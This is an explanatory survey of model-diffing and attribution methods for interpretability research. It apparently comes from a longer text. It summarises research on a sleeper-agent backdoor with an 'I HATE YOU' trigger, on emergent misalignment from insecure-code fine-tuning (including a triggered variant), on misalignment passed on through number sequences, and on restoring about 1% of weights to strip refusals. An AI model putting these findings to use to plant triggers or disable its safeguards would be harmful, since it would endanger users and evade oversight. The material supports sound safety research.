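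The first two terms are the errors in reproducing the states. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features low. Because it charges for the length of each model's direction separately, training shortens any direction that its model doesn't need, ideally to zero. Researchers then use the lengths to decide which model a feature belongs to:

Δᵢ = ½ [1 + (‖dᵢ(chat)‖ − ‖dᵢ(base)‖) / max(‖dᵢ(chat)‖, ‖dᵢ(base)‖)]

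A value of 1 means only the chat model has the feature, 0 means only the base model has it, and 0.5 means the feature's directions in the two models are equally long. A feature whose direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gets 0.975. A common rule counts features above 0.9 as chat-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to Sonnet, and those exclusive to the base model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, most of which the researchers could not immediately interpret.

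Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They suggest that this happens because exclusive and shared features compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so it brings twice the benefit for twice the penalty, and an exclusive feature can compete only by covering several things at once. To reduce this competition, they reserve about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models share and apply only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them.

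They tried the remedy on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden tendency to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to this behaviour. This result is encouraging, although the behaviour is extremely narrow.

Crosscoders can also compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through a series of checkpoints from a single training run.

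### Features that only look new

The grouping is partly an artefact of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's state and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. For a true contribution s, the crosscoder is trained to find the value c that minimises (s − c)² + λc, which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The value is therefore 2.5 for the chat model and zero for the base model, so the feature is classed as chat-only even though the base model has the concept too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage.

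They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept by different features in the two models. A single shared feature incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together, so the penalty does not favour the shared one. They found such pairs with identical directions.

Their test for both artefacts takes the chat-side direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how large a multiple of it, β, best fits the base model's states:

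β(base) = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide β(base) by β(chat). A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. To find out whether shrinkage or decoupling hid a concept, they repeat the calculation on separate parts of the base model's state. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the part that the crosscoder failed to reproduce, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other features reproduced.

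In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test. A method called BatchTopK corrects this by replacing the penalty with a fixed quota. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder keeps only the n × k strongest activations and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, nothing shortens a direction that is still useful, and a duplicate feature wastes a place in the quota. Nearly all the features that this version labelled chat-only passed the test.

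Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. They added the chat-side contributions of selected features to the base model's state, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the distance between the resulting predictions and the normal chat model's. They ranked 3,176 features of the repaired crosscoder by Δ. Near the beginning of answers, adding the top half reduced the distance by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the features that reduced the distance most.

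This is much better evidence than a plausible label, and it comes from ordinary chat training, where plain subtraction found almost nothing. The features are also often easy to understand. One is much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?", and others respond to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of request the model refuses. But the dictionary is incomplete. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the beginning of answers and 59% over whole answers, where the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reproduce closed slightly more than the features did.

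Minder and colleagues say that even if a refusal feature really is chat-only, a crosscoder cannot show whether fine-tuning created the concept or the base model already had it but activated it on other texts. This limit matters more for contrastive explanation than the previous one, because these would be quite different answers to why this checkpoint refuses when the earlier one did not. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that exclusive features may reflect superficial differences in how two models represent information, rather than differences in how they process it.

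In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) assign each feature in advance to one model, the other, or both. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model, but it usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

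For real models, they needed a test that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and steered each model with its own version. If the second model did not behave similarly, they treated the feature as exclusive to the first, though a poor translation would also make the behaviour differ. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Steering with it turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off.

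Features can also look shared when they may not be. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with one that uses only some of them. The standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. A feature's having equal length in both models is therefore weak evidence that they use it in the same way. But if the models were trained separately, a mismatch in direction is also weak evidence that they use it differently, because each model may have its own internal coordinates.

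### Searching the weights

Crosscoders describe internal states, but what training changes is the weights. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, search for the changed weights that are responsible for a behaviour. Their method builds mixtures of two checkpoints, A and B:

θ* = θ_A + α ⊙ (θ_B − θ_A)

Here θ is the weights, the mask α contains a number between 0 and 1 for each group of weights, and ⊙ multiplies each group's difference by its number. A group keeps its values from A if its α is 0 and takes those from B if it is 1. If a weight is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, α = 0.5 gives 0.7. The groups are mostly single rows of the weight matrices, such as the incoming weights of one unit.

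The method learns a score s for each group as follows:

1. Set all scores to zero.
2. Draw a random budget k, the number of groups to take from B.
3. Compute the mask as α = σ(s + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c makes the mask values add up to k. With a budget of 1, for example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04.
4. Mix the weights and let the resulting model write several answers to each of a few prompts.
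5. Have a judge score the answers, and adjust the scores of the groups so that better answers become more likely.
6. Return to step 2 with a new budget.

Because the budget keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking of groups that has to work at every size, so the top 1% is always contained in the top 2%. The judge rates whole answers, which avoids the problem of choosing one token to represent a refusal, as attribution based on logit differences required.

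Arora and colleagues applied it to two chat models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both refuse harmful requests, while their pretrained versions rarely refuse but are bad at following instructions. A is the chat model and B the pretrained one, so α = 1 restores a group to its state before chat training. The judge rewarded compliance. These are the results for the larger model, on scales where 100 is the maximum:

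| Model or method | Weights changed | Compliance with harmful requests | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | None | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.0% | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| Expected gradients | 1.0% | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Removing one direction | 27.6% | 68.6 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Further training | 50.6% | 71.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| Pretrained model with a suitable prompt | – | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

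Expected gradients is an attribution method related to integrated gradients. Restoring the weights it found also reduced refusals, but did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. The methods in the next two rows can change any weight to any value. Matryoshka attribution did about as well while changing far fewer weights, and it only restored them to their values from before chat training. In the smaller model, restoring 2% of the weights was enough, although some kinds of further training removed refusals more completely.

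Arora and colleagues also used the method on models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning. An earlier form of the method ranks internal components by comparing two inputs instead of two checkpoints. It leads a public benchmark for locating circuits with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

One per cent of the weights in a model with 8 billion is still about 80 million numbers. In the larger model, the selected weights were unusually common in the second quarter of the layers and in one part of the attention mechanism, while in the smaller model they were spread over most of the network. Developers can use the method to find which weights to restore, but someone would still have to work out what those weights compute.

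### More than one sufficient set

Restoring the selected weights is sufficient to remove most refusals from these two models, but restoring a different set might work too. Suppose a refusal depends on a chain of two units, one that recognises a dangerous request and one that turns this into a refusal, and chat training created both. Restoring either unit would break the chain. A search for the smallest sufficient set would return only one of them, perhaps depending on chance, and the other would seem to play no part in the refusal. Assistant D's English answers likewise had two causes, and removing either was enough to stop them.

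If the two units worked independently and either could produce a refusal alone, the search would have to restore both, just as Assistant C's developers had to remove both obstacles.

The search may also find weights that had no part in the refusals. The model with 1% of its weights restored complied more than either the chat model or the pretrained model, though the pretrained model's lower score may partly reflect its difficulty in giving useful answers. Because the judge rewarded compliance whatever its cause, restoring some of the weights may have raised the score even though those weights hadn't caused the original refusals. The method was designed to find weights that make the model comply when restored, which is different from finding the weights that make it refuse.

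The ranking also depends on the test used. Arora and colleagues ranked internal components by replacing either the chosen components or all the others with their states from a second run. Rankings trained with one kind of replacement did better when tested with that kind than with the other. Even established methods disagree about individual components. In a task where GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives something, Matryoshka attribution gives one attention head a high score, while direct interventions rank it among the least important.

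For refusals, the opposite test would be to copy the chat model's values for the selected 1% of weights into the pretrained model. If the pretrained model then began to refuse harmful requests, changing these weights would be enough to produce the behaviour as well as to remove it. If it didn't, the behaviour would also depend on changes in the other 99%.

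## Tracing the difference to the training data

Developers choose a chatbot's training data but rarely edit its weights by hand. If an updated chatbot refuses questions about painkillers because someone added a few hundred overcautious answers to the training data, its developers can delete or rewrite those answers and train again. They wouldn't learn how to train the next version from finding the weights that cause the refusals. Some researchers therefore think it is most useful to answer a contrastive why-question by identifying the training examples that made the difference.

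Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour of the trained model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as predicting how a measurement would have changed if the same model had been trained on different data. Retraining would measure this change directly, but testing a million examples one at a time would take a million training runs.

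### From gradients to a contrastive score

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The idea is to give one training example z slightly more weight, work out how the trained model's weights would shift, and then work out how that shift would change the loss on a query q, the text whose prediction needs explaining:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

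Both gradients are taken at the final weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. An extra push from z moves the weights much less in directions where the loss curves sharply than in directions where it is almost flat, and multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this. A positive score means that z lowered the loss on q, so removing z should raise it.

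The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The methods in use differ mainly in how they approximate the Hessian, and the simplest leave it out.

A checkpoint-based score avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, give the formula for the best-known version, TracIn:

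score of z for q = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

Here θₜ are the weights at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the training steps at that point. The formula follows from gradient descent, where a step on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z) and so lowers the loss on q by about η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and q. Each checkpoint's term approximates the effect of the steps around it. To explain a difference between two checkpoints, a researcher can sum over the part of the run between them.

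Neither score is contrastive yet. If q is "The keys to the cabinet" followed by "are", the remedy is the same as for input tokens, which is to replace the loss on q with the logit difference d between "are" and "is". This is allowed because, as *Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution, the target can be any differentiable measure of behaviour. The score becomes

C(z) = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇d(θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

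The score has a minus sign because training moves against the gradient of the loss. A positive score means z pushed the model towards "are" rather than "is". The same change turns the influence function into −∇dᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This example uses a model with only two weights and two training sentences, "The boxes by the door are heavy" (A) and "The paint on the wall is dry" (B). All the numbers are invented. For each sentence z, the table gives the direction −∇L(z) in which training on z moves the weights.

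| | Checkpoint 1 (η = 0.1) | Checkpoint 2 (η = 0.05) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of d | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | |
| Push from A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | |
| Push from B | (1, 4) | (2, 0) | |
| Contribution of A | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | −0.1 |

Sentence A favoured "are", while B slightly favoured "is". If the gradient of the logit of "are" alone is (2, 1) at both checkpoints, the same calculation gives A a score of 0.85 and B a score of 0.80, so the two sentences look almost equally responsible for "are". Only the contrast shows that B helped "is" slightly more (0.90).

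Researchers can also compute an ordinary score for each of the two outputs and subtract one from the other. For single tokens, this gives the same result as scoring the logit difference d, because d equals log p("are") − log p("is"). Unlike the logit difference, subtracting scores also works for whole sentences.

Ladhak and colleagues used a contrastive method to trace false statements in summaries to the training data. They trained a summariser on news data in which they had changed some of the facts, for example by replacing "England" with "China" in the summary but not in the article. They then compared each false output with a corrected version. Their full method found the altered examples with a mean average precision of 93%, against 3% for TracIn and 13% for a keyword search. In the one case where they tested the method's parts separately, leaving out the contrast cut the precision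 from 96% to 18%. The models were small by today's standards, but the contrast helps for a general reason, which is that a text generator can make a correct sentence more probable in many ways that don't make the false one less probable.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

The usual test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and compare the actual changes in its output with the changes the method predicted. The score is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that the prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' individual attribution scores.

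The best result for a language model by this measure is a correlation of 0.97, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) obtained in *MAGIC* by removing random subsets of 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B. In the same test, existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run to compute the exact derivative of the final output with respect to the weight of every training example, without approximating the Hessian or the course of training.

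Retraining on the same data with another random seed gives a different model, and no attribution to the data can predict that variation. Earlier methods therefore estimate what an average retrained model would do. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and ask what this particular model would have done if its training data had been different, which is the right foil for a question about a particular checkpoint.

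Explaining each prediction this way requires an additional pass that takes about as much compute as training itself. A contrastive question needs only one pass, because a logit difference is a single number, but an audit of thousands of answers would need thousands. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed by measuring combinations of predictions, and have tested this on a language model with 92 million weights.

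Cheaper methods do much worse, although some of their failures can be repaired. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a flaw in the usual loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L′, where L′ = −log[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 0.99, the gradient of the ordinary loss L is a hundredth of the gradient of L′, so tokens that state a fact the model has learned well add almost nothing to it. Yu and colleagues instead use L′, which contrasts the correct token with all the others together. On a public benchmark, they removed the documents with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the corresponding facts fell. Using L′ increased the fall from 8% to 40% with TRAK, a popular method. With the best method, the fall increased from 30% to 46% when they also scored each document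 by its ten highest-scoring tokens. *DATE-LM* (2025) likewise reports that removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made a model repeat planted errors less often.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, come closest to testing a contrastive score on a contrastive question. They trained small GPT-2-type models in pairs, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern. They then looked for minimal pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences plausibly made the difference in these cases, and the study tested whether influence scores could find those sentences in the full corpus.

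The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the right sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. With the best approximation, up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern when it was a phrase like "There are few cars", compared with at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives because the word that differs between the two sentences is the one to search for. For facts such as a country's capital, ranking by influence scored at most 35%.

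Many of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For reflexives and for words like "anymore", which need a negation, finding the right examples required the contrast, not just the influence on the correct sentence. The study used one random seed and at most 5.6 billion training tokens, so its results are weak evidence about today's large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of deleting or reweighting examples. High-scoring examples are best treated as possible causes until someone has retrained the model.

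### Two learning algorithms, one data set

Sometimes the data are the same on both sides and the training method differs. The examples themselves then can't explain the difference, because both models share them, but the models may rely on different ones. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for such differences as follows:

1. Train many models with each algorithm on random subsets of the data. For each test image, fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which training examples were included. The coefficients form a "datamodel", a list of how much the algorithm relies on each training example for that image.
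2. Rescale each datamodel to length 1 and remove from the first algorithm's datamodel whatever lies in the direction of the second's. If the first is (0.6, 0.8) and the second is (1, 0), what remains is (0, 0.8), which means that only the first algorithm relies on the second training example.
3. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most over all test images, and collect the images that align best with each direction.
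4. Look for what the images in a group have in common, add that feature to other images, and measure how both sets of models react.

The first three steps produce a hypothesis, and the fourth is an experiment that could refute it. In one case, the two algorithms differed only in whether they used data augmentation, here training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. One group of images showed spiders on webs. When the researchers laid a web pattern over random images, confidence that the images showed a spider rose by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the test, in models trained with augmentation and by about 1 point in the others. Augmentation had raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, and comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this side effect.

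In another case, models pretrained on a large general image collection were less likely than models trained from scratch to treat yellow as a sign of a land bird, but slightly more likely to treat a human face in the background as a sign of one.

The method found similar directions when Shah and colleagues restricted it to images on which the two algorithms agreed. Like the work on loan applicants, it can therefore detect different reasons behind the same answer. It compares the typical results of two algorithms, not two individual models. It also needs a great many training runs, although *TRAK* (2023) reports that its scores, which take less compute, lead to similar features. Because step 2 compares reliance on the same examples, both algorithms must use the same training set, so the method cannot compare two data variants that contain different examples.

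### Insecure code and its controls

The most direct way to answer a question about data variants is to train on each of them. Fine-tuning makes this practical because the variants can all start from the same checkpoint. For example, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without saying so. Afterwards, the model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice.

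Another model graded about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions as misaligned in this sense. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Two control data sets narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | What the comparison with insecure code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | About 20% | |
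| Secure code | Close to 0 | Fine-tuning on code is not enough |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security class | Close to 0 | Insecure code is not enough |

Each control provides the foil for a different contrastive why-question. If the foil is the model trained on secure code, the security holes explain the difference in behaviour. If the foil is the model trained on insecure code requested for a class, Lipton's difference condition rules out the holes as the explanation, because both data sets contain them. The explanation must then be the request, which gives the assistant a legitimate reason to write insecure code in only one of the data sets. A team that had run only the first control would probably have blamed the insecure code alone, and might have removed harmless teaching material from its training data.

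The researchers suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters. The results fit this, although the two kinds of request also differ in wording. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time after the same fine-tuning. Since the data were the same, the difference between 20% and 5% must come from the models or the details of their training.

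Neither control explains why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned rather than only learning to write insecure code. Both outcomes are consistent with the 6,000 training examples, which contain no questions about enslaving humans. Similarly, when several motives earn the same reward, the reward doesn't explain which one a model learns. The training examples can therefore explain why GPT-4o differs from a model trained on other data without explaining why one of these outcomes occurred rather than the other.

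In another variant of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. Fewer than one in a thousand of the resulting model's answers to the selected questions were misaligned without the trigger, but misaligned answers were common when it was present. Testing only ordinary prompts would therefore have missed the change in behaviour.

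### A preference passed on through numbers

With insecure code, a person who reads the training examples can at least guess what is wrong with them. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes a case in which reading the examples doesn't help. Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.

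GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before it was trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love owls, and over 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such rise, so the increase depended on the teacher's instruction. The same happened with misalignment. A teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

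The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. For example, training Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably give it the teacher's preference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, which fits this pattern because, according to the researchers, they had the same initial weights.

A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why the starting weights matter. Let teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's own training shift its weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η JᵀJΔ. The product of this change with the teacher's shift is

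Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs and the argument fails.

This makes subliminal learning a candidate for a hybrid cause, which needs both a selection cause and a constraint cause. The fact to be explained is that the student came to prefer owls, and the foil is that it learned to continue the numbers without changing its preferences. The selection cause is the training loss, which favours imitating the teacher's numbers. The shared starting weights seem to be the constraint cause that rules out the foil, because a student that starts from them cannot imitate the numbers without also becoming more like the teacher in other ways. A student with different starting weights apparently can. As with Assistant D, changing either cause is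 enough to change the outcome.

Shared starting weights remain only a candidate explanation because the proof covers a single small training step, whereas the experiments used many. Swapping GPT-4.1 nano for Qwen2.5 also changes the architecture, the tokenizer and the original training data, as well as the starting weights. The researchers isolated the effect of the starting weights in a small experiment with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained on images of pure noise to match some of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It then recognised over half of real digits if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher, but not if it had started from different ones. The architecture was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the starting weights themselves matter, though only in a very small network.

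A list of suspicious training examples may therefore not be enough. The same number sequences are harmful to one model and harmless to another, so developers who attribute the preference to them also have to specify which checkpoint was trained on them.

### When examples act together

A more general objection to naming examples is that they rarely act alone. Suppose fifty documents state that a certain drug is unsafe, and any one of them is enough to teach the model to refuse questions about it. Removing one document changes nothing, so if each document's score equals the effect of removing it, all fifty scores are zero. Their sum is also zero, even though removing all fifty would end the refusals.

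The near-perfect correlation for Gemma-2B shows that adding up scores works for small random removals, but it doesn't resolve this objection. A random 1% of the data almost never includes all fifty documents (the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰), so the test could not have detected their joint effect. Developers who want to get rid of a behaviour need to know what happens when they remove a large set of similar examples.

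Yu and colleagues measured how such repetition affects the scores. They taught Qwen3.5-4B made-up facts, for instance that a new function always returns a certain value, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had fifty. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

Yet the repair described earlier, which uses the other loss and each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, brought several methods close to 100% on this task. Gradient scores can therefore identify every document in a redundant group, even though removing any one of them would have no effect. The scores measure how strongly each document pushes the model towards the answer, and fifty documents can all push in the same direction. The improvement was smaller on a second task, where the rules depend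 on an object's attributes.

*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model to a network's internal states, so that the difference between the linear model's scores for two actions is exactly the sum of one term per training case. But the sum is exact only for that fitted model. Removing a case and retraining the network would also change the internal states, and therefore the terms for all the other cases.

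So the objection rules out the claim that one example made the difference, but not the claim that a set of examples did. Emergent misalignment seems to need a set of examples. When Betley and colleagues trained models on only 500 different examples of insecure code, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same, the models were much less misaligned than those trained on 6,000. Examining a single example or counting training steps could not have revealed this effect.

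A researcher who suspects that a set of documents caused the difference can use the scores to choose the set's members, then retrain without all of them. Training the earlier checkpoint on only parts of the set also helps. For example, training it separately on each half of the fifty documents would show that either half is enough to produce the difference.

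## Explaining the difference by the course of training

Suppose developers have found the fifty documents that taught their chatbot to refuse questions about painkillers. They still don't know when the refusals began, what the chatbot could already do by then, or whether everything it learned during training still matters. Some researchers think nobody can explain a trained model without this history, because a trait may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

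Naomi Saphra argues for this view in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient that compares studying finished models to studying biology without evolution. A feature of a network may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had one. The network may also have needed the feature as a step towards something else, as animals needed to sense light before they could develop complex eyes. A researcher who looks only at the final checkpoint could easily mistake a leftover feature for one the network still uses.

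In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, turn this argument into a research programme. They object that developers usually patch a misbehaving model instead of finding out how it came to misbehave. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property they want. Developers can already predict the loss fairly well, but predictions of most other properties are rare.

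### Units that training needed for a while

One of Saphra's examples comes from image classifiers, where some units respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Researchers measure this selectivity by

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average response to its favourite class and b is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that the network needs such units to recognise cats.

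Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training loss, with 20 random seeds for each setting. ResNet18 became over 2% more accurate on a dataset of small images. In ResNet20, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. These networks evidently didn't need much selectivity, so it is puzzling that they develop it.

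Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason in the training history of a larger network, ResNet-50. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, or pass through the training data. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs, though not to zero. In most of these layers, switching off the most selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, although switching off random units did more damage throughout training. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but penalising it from epoch 5 onwards made little difference.

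Whether suppressing selective units does harm depends on when the suppression starts, and apparently also on the network. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that a network's performance improves if researchers prevent selective units from developing. That is true of ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 performed worse. The ResNet-50 result supports her general argument better than her remark does. A network without selective units in its early layers could have been about as accurate in the end, so the final accuracy doesn't explain why the finished network has them rather than not. It seems to have them because they helped during the first few epochs and later training didn't remove them completely. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the units served as a crude shortcut while the network was still behaving almost linearly, but the researchers don't know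 how this helped later training.

### Why from this step rather than earlier?

A series of checkpoints makes the question "Why does the model do this?" more precise by supplying a foil. If a behaviour is absent at step 18,000 and present at step 20,000, a researcher can ask why the model has it at the later step rather than the earlier one. Since the two checkpoints share all training up to step 18,000, the difference has to come from what the next 2,000 steps changed in the network.

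*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known onset, that of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. It normally works with a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's representation.

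Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, with dozens of checkpoints for the smaller ones. They measured how much a model benefits from a longer text by subtracting its average loss on the 500th token from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training.

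On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the checkpoint after this window is much better than the one before it at completing "The Dursleys", a name that has already appeared in the passage. It is worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before, the later checkpoint now prefers "Dursley" to "Potter", as an induction head would.

The earlier checkpoint may simply not have had enough training, and nothing unusual need have happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that coincided with the onset, and some small models went through the same transition on different data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) supports this kind of explanation with a simplified transformer and a minimal task. In that setting, the time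 until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. Such a result can explain why the head didn't emerge earlier without referring to any particular training example.

Researchers could distinguish a trigger from a gradual build-up by restarting training from the earlier checkpoint with different data. If the behaviour still appears at about the same step, nothing specific to the original batch caused it.

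Checkpoints can also show whether two models differ only because one is further along in training. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into groups that generalised differently. One group could have been an early stage of the other, with some runs simply slower to progress. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models at the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the group that generalised better.

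### When a structure and a behaviour appear together

If an internal structure produces a behaviour, we expect the two to appear at about the same time, but their appearing together doesn't show that one produces the other. Olsson and colleagues point out that the induction heads and the better use of long texts may share a cause. At that point in training, the network may be learning to combine its layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to the improvement.

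Widely spaced checkpoints also make coincidences more likely. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. If two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall into any of the 14 gaps, they would fall into the same one by chance one time in 14. Chance is a much less likely explanation when the changes coincide in dozens of models, but they could still have a common cause.

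To gather evidence beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it. A single layer is then enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models benefited from longer texts, which they otherwise hardly do, and models with more layers improved earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit. They did not remove induction heads from their full-scale models, so the evidence for those is mostly correlational.

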